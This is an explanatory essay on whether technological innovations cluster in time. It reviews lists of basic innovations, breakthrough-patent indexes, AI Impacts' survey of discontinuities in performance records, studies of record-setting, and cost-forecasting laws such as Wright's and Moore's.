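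In 1992 the American doctor John Eng found a similar but longer-lasting substance in the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard. A synthetic version, exenatide, went on sale for type 2 diabetes in 2005, but patients had to inject it twice a day. Chemists at the Danish company Novo Nordisk made the human hormone last longer by attaching a fatty acid to it. Their first such drug, liraglutide, is injected once a day, and the United States approved it for diabetes in 2010 and for obesity in 2014. Their next, semaglutide, is injected once a week and was approved there for diabetes in 2017 and for obesity in 2021.

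Drugs that imitate the hormone then gained American approval for four new conditions in 17 months, some 37 years after researchers learned what it did. In March 2024 regulators approved semaglutide for preventing heart attacks and strokes in people with heart disease and excess weight. In December they approved tirzepatide, which also imitates a second gut hormone, for sleep apnoea in people with obesity. They approved semaglutide for kidney disease in people with diabetes in January 2025, and for a form of liver disease in August 2025.

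The approvals came closer together than the ideas behind them, largely because companies ran the trials over overlapping years. The heart trial enrolled more than 17,000 people and ran from 2018 to 2023. Several of the uses also depend partly on weight loss, so they are less independent than they appear. In November 2025 Novo Nordisk reported that semaglutide had failed to slow early Alzheimer's disease in two large trials.

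## Counts of major inventions and breakthrough patents

Researchers need a record that covers every field to test whether unrelated discoveries bunch together in time, because a single field such as antibiotics can't show this. They have compiled lists of the most important innovations of the past two centuries and, more recently, have used the text of millions of patents to identify breakthroughs.

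### How the lists are made

The lists contain *basic innovations*, new products or processes that the compiler considers fundamentally important. Compilers date each one to its first commercial success, which may come decades after the invention. They have no objective rule for choosing innovations, and Silverberg notes that most have relied on expert opinion.

*Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?* (Kleinknecht 1987) compares three such lists, by Gerhard Mensch, J. J. van Duijn, and Heinz-Dieter Haustein and Erich Neuwirth. It reports that they have 133, 158 and 170 entries for 1800 to 1968, or 461 in all, but only 311 different innovations. At least 161 innovations, more than half, therefore appear on only one list. These counts are approximate because compilers describe the same innovation differently. For example, one may date the steamship to the first ship that made money,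 and another to the first Atlantic crossing. Mensch published first and the others knew his list, so the lists would probably agree even less if all three had been compiled independently. Van Duijn compiled his list independently of Haustein and Neuwirth, and the two lists overlap only modestly.

A simple count also gives every entry equal weight. In *Long Waves in World Industrial Production, Energy Consumption, Innovations, Inventions, and Patents*, Haustein and Neuwirth (1982) tried to correct for this by grading 182 inventions and innovations on two seven-step scales, one for how widely people could apply them and one for how advanced they were. Each step up either scale multiplied an innovation's weight by about 1.5, so one at the top of both scales counted 100 times as much as one at the bottom of both. They admitted that innovations were often hard to place exactly on the scales.

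### Did depressions bring innovations forward?

In a 1975 book, published in English as *Stalemate in Technology*, Mensch argued that basic innovations cluster in depressions, such as those of the 1880s and 1930s. He reasoned that in good times firms earn enough from existing products that they have no reason to risk money on radical ideas. As their markets fill up, they turn to minor improvements and then to changes that are barely improvements at all. They take up the neglected ideas only when profits collapse. In Mensch's data, inventions were scattered more randomly than innovations, as one would expect if depressions affected when firms launched new ideas but not when inventors had them.

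Mensch's depressions were the low points of long waves, swings of about fifty years in prices and output that the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff described in the 1920s. Goldstein, in *The Long Wave Debate 3*, compared 33 scholars' dates for these waves and found that most agreed closely, with low points near 1790, 1848, 1893 and 1940. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the scholars relied on prices, which are much easier to find for early periods than output figures.

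The economists Clark, Freeman and Soete criticized Mensch's sample in 1981. He had taken his cases from a 1958 book by Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman, which was mainly about invention and was not meant to be a representative sample. Clark and his colleagues also objected to how he selected cases from it and to some of his dates. They thought that innovations bunched mostly at the beginning of an upswing, and that when an innovation began to spread mattered more than when it was launched.

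Kleinknecht agreed that Mensch's list had too few innovations from the early years of recoveries. He merged the three lists, counting an innovation once for each list that included it, and compared periods when he expected many innovations with periods when he expected few. He found very little evidence of waves before the middle of the 19th century but two broad waves after it, each starting about 10 to 15 years before an economic upswing. The pattern also appears in the separate lists. Haustein and Neuwirth's list averages 0.86 innovations a year in 1861–81, 1.76 in 1881–1901, 0.81 in 1901–27 and 1.44 in 1927–62.

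Kleinknecht then tried a source independent of the three lists, R. Baker's collection of about 1,000 "breakthrough" British patents on 363 items, from the addressograph to the zip fastener. The waves were weaker but still statistically significant between 1881 and 1962. By then Clark, Freeman and Soete had accepted that innovations might bunch, though they still saw no evidence that depressions caused the bunching.

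### Testing against chance

Silverberg objects that Kleinknecht's test is designed for quantities that follow a bell curve, whereas the number of basic innovations in a year is usually a small whole number such as 0, 1 or 2. The proper comparison is with a Poisson process. Dividing the record into rich and poor periods before testing it is also risky, because a researcher who draws the boundaries around chance clusters will find a difference.

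Merging the lists also counts some innovations more than once, which can make a random record look clustered. If every innovation appeared on exactly two lists, the mean count would double but the variance would quadruple, so a purely random record would have a variance twice its mean instead of equal to it. With the overlaps in Kleinknecht's lists, repeated counting alone would make the variance about 1.7 to 2 times the mean if the lists agreed on every date. Repeated counting didn't create his waves, since he also found them in the separate lists, but it makes the merged list unsuitable for testing whether the counts vary more than they would by chance.

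Innovations also became more frequent over time. In *Long waves and 'evolutionary chaos' in a simple Schumpeterian model*, Silverberg and Lehnert (1993) fitted a Poisson process whose average rate rises by a fixed percentage each year. The best fit was between 0.5% and 1%, depending on the list, which makes innovations three to seven times as frequent after two centuries. A test that ignores this rise will find a cluster of innovations in the later years even if their timing is random. Allowing for the trend made the overdispersion much smaller but didn't eliminate it.

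In *Breaking the Waves*, Silverberg and the economist Bart Verspagen combined van Duijn's list with Haustein and Neuwirth's, counting each innovation once and using the earlier date when the two disagreed. They compared the Poisson process with a *negative binomial* model, in which the average rate itself varies at random.

In a simplified example of such a model, major inventions average three a decade, but the underlying rate in each decade is either one or five, with equal probability. The variance of the count is then seven. About 19% of decades will have no major inventions, compared with 5% under a Poisson process with the same average, and about 19% will have six or more, compared with 8%. These clusters are real, but because the rate is set independently each decade, a rich decade is no more likely than a poor one to be followed by another rich decade.

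The negative binomial model fitted the record of basic innovations significantly better than the Poisson process, which means that the innovations cluster. But Silverberg and Verspagen found that the clusters did not come at regular intervals, and that many innovations in one year did not make many more likely in the next.

If one basic innovation commonly led to others within a few years, the counts should show persistence. They show none, which is evidence against such chain reactions, although a test on a couple of centuries of small numbers could easily miss a weak one. This isn't evidence against bursts of applications, because the lists leave out most applications. For example, a list that includes the electric motor but none of the machines that factories attached to it can't show whether those machines followed quickly.

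Silverberg and Verspagen later showed how such clusters might arise without long waves. They modeled the space of possible technologies using percolation theory, the mathematics of how connected paths form through a partly blocked grid. In the model, innovations cluster more when only the more radical ones are counted. This would explain why total patent numbers change fairly smoothly over time while counts of radical innovations rise and fall sharply.

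### Cycles in the same data

In *Cycles in basic innovations*, de Groot and Franses (2005) analysed Silverberg and Verspagen's list and reached a very different conclusion. The list covers 1764 to 1976, with between zero and eight innovations a year. For every cycle length from 1 to 66 years, de Groot and Franses fitted a rising trend plus a wave of that length. The best fits were at 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years, so they combined those five waves in a single model and concluded that innovations follow all five cycles.

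The evidence for most of these cycles is weak. In the combined model, the probability of a wave at least this strong arising by chance is 11% for the 13-year cycle and 34% for the 34-year one, so neither is statistically significant. The probabilities for the other three are 0.8% for 5 years, 0.5% for 24 years and 0.01% for 61 years. But de Groot and Franses chose the cycles as the best of 66 candidates. If all 66 tests were independent, chance alone would make about three of them significant at the usual 5% level. A cautious correction is to multiply each probability by 66, after which only the 61-year cycle remains significant. Even its probability is too low, because the model assumes a Poisson process, and Silverberg and Verspagen had shown that the same counts vary more than such a process allows.

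The 213-year record also covers only three and a half of the 61-year cycles, with peaks in 1819, 1880 and 1941. The combined pattern's relationship with the economy changed over that time. Until about 1850, innovations were scarcest when the long wave was at its lowest, but after 1883 they were most common at those low points. De Groot and Franses leave this reversal for further research. A theory in which depressions set off innovation can explain only the later period.

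Researchers may also find cycles of about half a century because their records are short. Silverberg's *When is a Wave a Wave?* (2005) considers series, such as national output, that have swings of every length, with the longest swings the largest. In any limited record of such a series, the strongest cycle will seem to be about half as long as the record. Economists with 100 to 150 years of figures will therefore keep finding cycles of 50 to 60 years, even if that length has no special meaning.

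Kleinknecht and van der Panne (2006), in *Who was right?*, reanalysed several compilers' lists and argued for rehabilitating Schumpeter's view that innovations cluster. They and Silverberg agree that clusters exist but disagree about whether the clusters form waves connected with the economy. More tests on the same few hundred innovations seem unlikely to settle that question.

### Breakthrough patents

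Patents provide a much larger record, but most are of little importance, so researchers usually identify the important ones by counting citations from later patents. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, point out that the American patent office recorded citations consistently only from 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent of 1876 received its first recorded citation in 1956 and had ten by 2018, one fewer than a 2002 patent for a method of swinging on a swing.

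Kelly and colleagues used the wording of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010 to identify breakthroughs. They defined a breakthrough as a patent whose wording is unlike that of earlier patents but like that of later ones.

Kelly and colleagues compare the words in each pair of patents and give the pair a similarity score between 0 and 1. Rare words count for more than common ones, and the researchers measure a word's rarity at the date of the earlier patent in the pair. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for a motor, for example, was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which later became very common. If they measured rarity across all patents, the phrase would barely count, and Tesla's patent would seem unrelated to those that built on it.

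Kelly and colleagues measure a patent's importance by dividing its total similarity to patents filed in the following ten years by its total similarity to those filed in the previous five. A 1990 General Motors patent for an alternating-current ignition system does not stand out because it resembles earlier patents as well as later ones. Elias Howe's 1846 sewing machine patent was not closely similar to any earlier patent, but it was closely similar to sixteen filed in the next five years. The researchers subtract each year's average score from the scores of that year's patents, call the top tenth of all patents breakthroughs, and count the breakthroughs in each year relative to the American population.

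To check the method, they compiled about 250 historically significant patents. On average, these ranked above 74% of all patents by the text measure and above 54% by citations. With yearly averages removed, the figures were 78% and 75%. The text measure also badly misranked some patents, placing Samuel Morse's patent for his code in the bottom 3% and, after the yearly adjustment, Alfred Nobel's dynamite patent in the bottom tenth.

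The index has three high periods. The first began around 1870 and came from the telephone, electric lighting and improvements to railways. The second, from 1920 to 1935, came mainly from chemicals, including new plastics, and from electricity. The third began in the 1980s and came from computing, genetics and telecommunications. Each field's share of all patents changed little over the whole period, but the breakthroughs moved from field to field. The raw number of patents per person, by contrast, was roughly flat from 1870 to 1930, fell until 1980 and then rose steeply.

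### Does the method favour waves?

The measure used by Kelly and colleagues favors discoveries that set off a rush of invention to some extent, because a patent scores highly only if many similar patents follow within ten years. An invention whose uses took thirty years to develop would score poorly however important it became, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may underrate such inventions.

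A single discovery can also be counted many times. Most of the early telephone patents rank in the top 1%, and several early sewing machine patents rank almost as high. Kelly and colleagues' first wave therefore partly reflects how many people patented versions of the same few inventions. Dividing by similarity to earlier patents limits this effect, because once a field has been crowded for a few years, its new patents resemble earlier ones.

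Changes in patenting habits have a similar effect. When companies start to patent something they had not patented before, the earliest of these patents will have many similar successors even if inventors work no faster. Kelly and colleagues give the recent rise of software patents as an example, so this problem mainly affects the third wave. The number of breakthroughs also depends on the total number of patents, which rose steeply in those years.

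The yearly adjustment works in the opposite direction. Kelly and colleagues make it because wording changes over time and old documents scan badly, and they assume that both problems affect all patents of a given year equally. If every patent in a decade were twice as important as those of the decade before, the adjustment would remove the whole difference. The index measures how far the best patents of a year stand out from ordinary ones, so it would not show a general rise in quality.

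The lists depend on experts' judgments and the patent index on the wording of documents, yet both show more innovation around the 1880s and the 1930s than in the years between. None of the problems above explains this agreement, so the two high periods are probably real. The first patent wave starts about a decade before the corresponding wave in Kleinknecht's data, which is plausible because inventors usually file patents before anyone sells the product. Two or three high periods in 170 years are too few to show a cycle, and the patent waves look more like application bursts in a few fields than a bunching of unrelated discoveries.

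### From innovation to productivity

Kelly and colleagues also found that productivity grew faster after years with many breakthroughs. Since the Second World War, a one-standard-deviation rise in their index (a rise of typical size) has been followed by total factor productivity growth about 0.5 percentage points a year faster over the next decade. For 1889–1957 they had data only on output per hour, which grew 1.5 to 2 points a year faster after a rise of the same size.

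Comparisons between industries are more convincing than these national figures, because any two series with a few broad swings may line up by chance. Among 86 manufacturing industries since 1987, the same relative rise in an industry's breakthroughs was followed by productivity growth 1 to 1.2 percentage points a year faster over the next five years. This estimate accounts for anything that affected all industries in a given year. Breakthroughs were unrelated to growth in the preceding years, which makes it less likely that industries patented more because they were already growing. A similar index based on citations did not predict industry productivity.

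Studies based on lists of innovations find a much longer delay. Silverberg and Lehnert put it at 20 to 30 years, and Haustein and Neuwirth estimated that industrial output follows innovation by 21 years. Haustein and Neuwirth gave as an example the many innovations of 1931–49 and the growth that followed the war. But innovation and output were only moderately related (0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1), and post-war growth had many other causes.

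These results may be compatible. Kelly and colleagues looked no more than ten years ahead, so they could not have seen an effect that peaked after 25 years. Their measure also favours inventions that other inventors took up quickly, whereas the lists include innovations such as new transport systems, which need decades of investment before most people can use them.

Silverberg and Lehnert also found that innovation affected the economy but not the reverse, which contradicts Mensch's theory that depressions bring innovations forward. Ordinary patents, however, do seem to respond to the economy. Haustein and Neuwirth found that the number of American patents follows industrial output by nine years, and the economist Jacob Schmookler had already argued in 1966 that inventors respond to demand. Silverberg suggests that both findings may be right, because most patents are for incremental improvements,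 which companies make where sales are growing, while Mensch was writing about radical innovations.

Some researchers avoid the delay by dating an innovation to the years when it spreads fastest. Using this method, Nebojsa Nakicenovic found that transport and energy systems replaced one another at regular intervals of about fifty years, while other technologies did not follow this pattern. Silverberg accepts that building a railway or road network can cause a wave of investment large enough to outweigh everything else, but considers the fifty-year spacing a mystery.

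### A few inventions with most of the value

Counts don't measure how much each innovation was worth. In 2000, the economists F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff compared eight sets of data on the returns from innovations. In every set, the top tenth earned between 48% and 93% of the total. This is strong evidence that value is concentrated in a small share of innovations, at least when value means the owner's returns rather than the benefit to everyone.

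If a few inventions are worth far more than the rest, total progress is jumpy even when inventors work at a constant rate and no discovery is general. Suppose inventors produce 100 inventions every year, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worth 1,000 units and is otherwise worth 1. The year's inventions are worth 100 units in total in about nine years out of ten, and 1,099 in most of the others. The total jumps elevenfold about once a decade, and half of all the value comes from one invention in a thousand.

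In a large economy with thousands of inventions, swings in their total value average out less when the values are more skewed. If every invention were worth roughly the same, four times as many would halve the swings relative to the total. Silverberg notes that the values may follow a *power law*, in which inventions become rarer by the same factor each time the value doubles. Under a power law, halving the relative swings takes eight times as many inventions if the top tenth holds 46% of the value, and about 2,000 times as many if it holds 81%. Didier Sornette and Daniel Zajdenweber used a power law of this kind in a simple growth model, and the growth rate fluctuated even though discoveries did not cluster.

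The measures that researchers use to find breakthroughs also do little to identify valuable inventions. Kelly and colleagues compared their scores of patent importance with an estimate of each patent's value to its owner, based on how the company's share price moved when the patent was granted. Among patents granted to the same firm in the same year and field, those at the 90th percentile of importance were worth less than half a percent more than those in the middle. Citations predict this value about as poorly. A small advance that keeps competitors out may earn its owner far more than a major one that others are free to develop further.

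## Performance records: jumps, steps and smooth trends

Performance records show how much better a new technology was than what came before, while counts of inventions and patents show only when it appeared. For some technologies, figures such as the speed of ocean crossings or the height of buildings go back centuries. Researchers can use them to draw the frontier record, which is the best performance anyone had reached by each date. A discovery that transformed a field should produce a jump in this record, or at least a bend.

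### Measuring a jump

The most systematic search for jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), which the group began in order to judge how suddenly AI might advance. The researchers call a jump a discontinuity and measure it in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

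This measure allows comparisons between bridges and bombs, but it also makes jumps look enormous in fields that had barely been improving. If the record had been rising by 20 units a year, the same machine would have been only five years early, and AI Impacts counted only discontinuities of at least ten years. It called those of at least a hundred years large, and it called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point broke with it.

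AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, and 20 of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. Ten events caused a discontinuity that was both large and robust:

| Event | Year | Record | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship | 1858 | largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
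| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | greatest altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | energy for a given weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
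| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A copper-oxide superconductor | 1987 | warmest superconductor | 140 |

On average, large robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress, and for 38% in the 12 trends that had at least one. Even in those trends, most of the progress came from smaller advances or from jumps too doubtful to call robust.

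The size of a jump also depends on the curve a researcher draws through the earlier points. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing at an increasing percentage rate, along a curve that headed towards infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. It was a commercial failure that never filled its holds, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

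Gaps in the data can also make steady progress look like a jump. In the example above, the record might have started rising by 40 units a year just after the first measurement, reaching 800 five years later. If there had been a figure for every year, no single advance would have been more than 19 years early. AI Impacts suspects something like this happened with the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibres from seeds. Eli Whitney's famous gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, while two obscure gins of 1747 and 1788 seem to have been more than a thousand years ahead, probably because nobody recorded the machines in between.

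Over about a thousand years, the energy in a given weight of explosive rose from about half that of TNT to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the energy of the same weight of TNT. Park and Magee suspected that missing data explained reported jumps, but it can hardly explain this one, because there were no unrecorded explosives in between.

### Thresholds and new rates

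Steady improvement can produce a jump when a technology has to pass a threshold before it can affect a record. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains the first non-stop transatlantic flight this way. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. But early planes could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing is about 1,600 miles. For 16 years planes became faster without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The jump came from years of gradual progress, so it would have surprised a shipping company more than someone who followed aviation.

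A jump in speed was almost unavoidable with missiles. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts out fast enough. Even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, more than twenty times the 288 knots of the fastest plane in AI Impacts' record. Grace points out that anyone comparing the speeds of rockets and planes could have predicted this jump.

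A threshold of this kind has little to do with a discovery that makes later inventions easy. Steamships faced a similar threshold because they had to burn less coal before they could reach the Far East profitably, and the decisive improvement was also gradual.

Other jumps are the start of a faster rate of progress. A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. In 1911 physicists found the first one, mercury, which superconducts below 4.2 kelvin (about −269 °C). Over the following decades the record temperature rose by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. Others quickly tested similar copper-containing ceramics, and the record passed 90 kelvin in 1987 and reached about 125 by 1988. AI Impacts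 puts the new rate at 5.7 kelvin a year.

Of the cases AI Impacts collected, superconductors come closest to the popular picture of a burst, in which one unexpected discovery opens a field and other researchers rush in. But those researchers found more superconductors, and the temperature record does not show how many uses anyone found for them. The faster rate is also based on only a few years of data, because the analysis stops in 1993.

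The printing press made book production grow faster without causing a remarkable jump. Western Europe's output of books doubled about every 104 years before the press and every 43 years afterwards. The jump at the time of the press was not much larger than those in nearby centuries, and a noisy series with data points 50 or 100 years apart will show some jumps of that size anyway. As with deaths from infection after the sulfa drugs, a search for jumps can miss an acceleration that matters more in the long run.

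Jumps and changes of rate often come together. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If this holds generally, a jump is a warning of further rapid progress. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, and part of it may result from how discontinuities are measured. When a record starts to rise much faster, the next measurement lies far above the old trend, so it counts as a discontinuity even without a separate leap.

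Jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the others averaged 0.7. Builders can often improve one feature dramatically by sacrificing others. Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile, but the shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun could hit nothing smaller than a city. The first transatlantic cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts found no discontinuity between 1840 and 2015 in the amount of information a link could carry multiplied by the distance it covered. Nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power but did not clearly make explosive energy cheaper. The evidence for jumps is weaker in measures that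 are closer to what people want from a technology.

### How common are jumps?

AI Impacts found a large, robust discontinuity in about a third of the 38 trends it studied, but the share among all technologies is probably much lower. Its figures are rough upper limits because the researchers searched for jumps by asking for suggestions, offering a reward for them and choosing trends that seemed likely to be discontinuous. However, they studied some trends for only a short part of their history, so they may have missed discontinuities in them.

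Nuño Sempere, who had investigated ship sizes independently of AI Impacts, tried to avoid this selection by taking 50 technologies from a general list on Wikipedia. Judging mostly from the Wikipedia article on each technology, Sempere classed progress as discontinuous in 19 cases, perhaps discontinuous in 13 and probably not discontinuous in 18. Twelve of the discontinuities looked big. Sempere guessed that a third of these would survive closer investigation, which gives 4 of the 50 technologies, or roughly one in ten.

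That guess looks reasonable. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the 50. Sempere had marked seven of those as plausibly having a big discontinuity, and AI Impacts had found such a discontinuity in three. If the same proportion held for all twelve, four or five would remain. But eight cases are few, and the technologies on the list vary widely in breadth. Robotics contains hundreds of separate technologies, so it is more likely to include at least one jump than the condom, which is also on the list. Sempere's estimate is a rough guide for broad fields and is probably too high for a narrow technology.

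### Records over millions of attempts

Grace and Sempere looked for rare, enormous leaps, while Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied ordinary records and all the failed attempts between them. They collected 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine domains. Four are scientific: superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks and biomedical prediction contests. The others are two websites for data-science competitions, a series of programming contests, Formula 1 racing, and laboratory experiments in which chains of people took turns improving a wheel. Every attempt has a score, so it is clear when somebody broke a record. About 85% of the attempts come from one competition site, Kaggle, but three patterns appeared in all nine domains, even the wheel experiments with their 1,400 attempts.

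The waits between records vary enormously. Most records come soon after the previous one, but most attempts fall within a few long stretches without a record.

The number of records grows more slowly than the number of attempts but faster than luck alone would allow. If all attempts were independent draws from the same pool, the latest of *n* attempts would have a 1 in *n* chance of being the best so far. The number of records would then grow like the natural logarithm of *n*, reaching seven or eight after 1,000 attempts and only about 14 after a million. If each attempt instead had a fixed chance of beating the best so far, the number of records would grow in proportion to the number of attempts.

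Finally, records come in runs. The more attempts people have made since the last record, the more further attempts the next one is likely to take. As a result, tasks in the same domain have very different numbers of records. The lists of basic innovations showed no such persistence from year to year, but they cover unrelated fields, whereas these records are tracked separately for each task.

Differences in difficulty could produce runs of this kind even if records on each task arrived at random. Suppose half the tasks yield a record every ten attempts on average, and half every hundred. After fifty attempts without a record, the task is almost certainly one of the hard ones, so the next wait will probably be long too. The same effect made the counts of innovations vary more than a Poisson process would produce. Yin and Wang prefer an explanation based on how people search for improvements.

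In their model, each solution has many components, each with a score between 0 and 1, and its performance is a weighted sum of the scores. In a radical attempt, the inventor draws a new random score for every component. In an incremental attempt, the inventor redraws the score of one component of the best existing solution. If the new score is higher, it sets a record and the inventor moves on to the next component. Otherwise the inventor tries the same component again.

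Incremental records come in runs because each success moves the search to a component nobody has yet refined. A component with a starting score of 0.5 takes two tries on average to improve, one at 0.9 takes ten, and one at 0.99 takes a hundred. High starting scores are rare, but the waits are proportionally longer, so components between 0.9 and 0.99 add as much to the average wait as those between 0.99 and 0.999. Each range adds about 2.3 attempts. With more attempts, inventors meet more of the rare, very long waits, so the average wait grows like ln *n* and the number of records grows like *n*/ln *n*. Between a thousand attempts and a million, ln *n* doubles, so the number of records grows about 500-fold and the chance that any one attempt sets a record falls only by about half.

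The formula for the total number of records is *p* × *n*/ln *n* + (1 − *p*) × ln *n*, where *n* is the number of attempts and *p* is the share of them that are incremental. If half are incremental, a million attempts bring roughly 36,000 incremental records and 7 radical ones. Yin and Wang assume that radical attempts vary by more than all the accumulated refinements, so the 7 radical records may matter far more than the 36,000 incremental ones. They made this assumption for simplicity and did not measure it. Their study counts records regardless of size, so it provides no evidence that a few discoveries account for most of the gain.

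The three patterns support the importance of building on the current best solution, but they don't show that radical innovation is necessary. Yin and Wang point out that their main predictions don't depend on *p*, as long as some attempts are incremental. The predictions hold even if *p* is 1 and nobody tries anything radical.

Yin and Wang have more direct evidence that one success makes the next easier for whoever can see it. In some of the programming contests, everyone could see the leading solutions throughout, while in others the organisers hid them for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed ones over the same length of time. In closed data-science contests, people who already held the record went on breaking it at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's chances of doing so fell steeply. This is close to Schumpeter's explanation of why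 innovations swarm.

In the model, each solution also has an unlimited number of components, so inventors never run out of things to refine. Real designs may have only a limited number.

Yin and Wang measure time in attempts, which makes their results hard to compare with history. Suppose no one sets a record between the thousandth attempt and the two-thousandth. At a hundred attempts a year, that gap lasts a decade. If the total number of attempts doubles every year, it lasts one year, as does the stretch from a million attempts to two million. Even records that depend on luck alone would then arrive steadily, because ln *n* rises by about 0.69 each time the number of attempts, *n*, doubles. Frontiers that advance irregularly when measured in attempts can therefore advance smoothly by the calendar if enough people join the search.

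### Steps in a parts catalogue

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) measured progress by calendar year in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*. They assembled about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues and looked closely at 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year they took the level that only the best 1% of that year's products reached, and defined the frontier as the best such level to date. An advance counts as substantial if it raises the frontier by more than about 26% between one usable year and the next.

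M'Hamdi and Jeong found that 49 of 63 episodes of substantial advance (77.8%) lasted a single year. They also examined 73 three-year windows that began with an advance. On average, the first year accounted for 79.3% of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. In the typical capability, only about 1.5% of products came within a quarter of the frontier.

The 77.8% share of one-year episodes does not show that progress is sudden, because advances that are merely rare would produce it too. If a substantial advance had an 11% chance of happening each year, independently of the years before, 89% of episodes would last one year, since only 11% of advances would be followed by another the next year. M'Hamdi and Jeong found roughly that rate in a wider set of 204 capabilities, with 270 advances in 2,449 yearly observations. The 29 capabilities may have advanced more often, but a share of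 77.8% is no higher than chance would give. The share stays between 72% and 83% for thresholds from about 12% to a doubling. All 18 of the largest episodes lasted a single year, as expected of even rarer events.

The 79.3% figure partly reflects how the windows were chosen. Each three-year window has to start with a large gain, but the next two years can be of any kind. Suppose yearly gains are independent and average 0.03 on the logarithmic scale. After a first-year gain of 0.20, the next two years add about 0.06, so the first year accounts for 77% of the total even though it did not slow the later gains. The result does rule out perfectly even growth, in which the first year would account for a third.

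Measuring progress by the best level to date also creates steps. Suppose a capability improves by about 11.6% a year, so that the best products should reach 100, 112, 125, 139 and 155 in successive years. The catalogue contains only what companies happened to launch, and the measured levels are 100, 120, 108, 118 and 155. The best level to date is then 100, 120, 120, 120 and 155, which shows two years without progress followed by a 29% jump. That jump counts as substantial, although none of the steady yearly gains would have.

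M'Hamdi and Jeong recognise most of these problems. They note that their definition of the frontier creates lasting steps, that a missing year can make several years' progress look like one, and that nobody has yet compared the results with a model of smooth progress. They tested the spacing of advances by shuffling the dates at random. When they shuffled only within eight-year blocks, to allow for slow changes in the pace of invention, the real spacing was not clearly different from chance. Adding 20 facts about the market, such as the number of competing manufacturers, made their predictions of advances worse.

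Marketing researchers had described similar steps two decades earlier. Sood and Tellis (2005) studied 14 technologies and found long periods of little improvement followed by spurts. Gas-discharge lamps stagnated for almost 20 years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years, before a large advance put gas discharge in front again. With two colleagues, Sood and Tellis later turned this pattern into a forecasting method called Step And Wait, which predicts how long a technology will stay still and how far it will then move. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tested the method on the last five years of data for 25 technologies, including batteries, printers and computer monitors. Step And Wait forecast better than smooth curves such as constant percentage improvement.

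The step model's success against rival forecasts is better evidence for it than a description of past steps, but the way the data were recorded favoured it. Sood and colleagues recorded the best product on sale each year, which cannot improve until a company launches a better one, and they counted any improvement, however small, as a step. They also found that technologies with long waits between steps tend to take large ones, so a slow start to a decade does not necessarily mean little progress over the whole decade.

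### Smooth curves and how to forecast them

Researchers who study costs see much smoother progress. They usually fit one of two formulas. Under Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. (Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's original version was about the number of transistors on a chip.) Under Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. The graph of Wright's law is called an experience curve.

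Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart in practice. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, and production doubles every four years, then the cost falls by about 5.4% a year, the kind of constant yearly fall that Moore's law describes. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such formulas on 62 technologies. They made forecasts using only the data available at each past date, then compared them with what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error grew steadily with the length of the forecast, by 2.5% a year.

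*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that the errors of the two laws rise and fall together. This is a slightly disappointing result for Wright's law, since its forecasts were made using companies' actual future production.

A smooth law fitted to past data can hide many jumps. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) models Moore's law as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from the new level. A lucky year therefore lowers expected costs in every later year. Forecasts become less certain further into the future, even if the average rate of progress never changes. Moore's law may have done badly against Step And Wait partly because Sood and colleagues fitted one curve through the whole history, so its forecasts did not necessarily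 start from the latest observed value.

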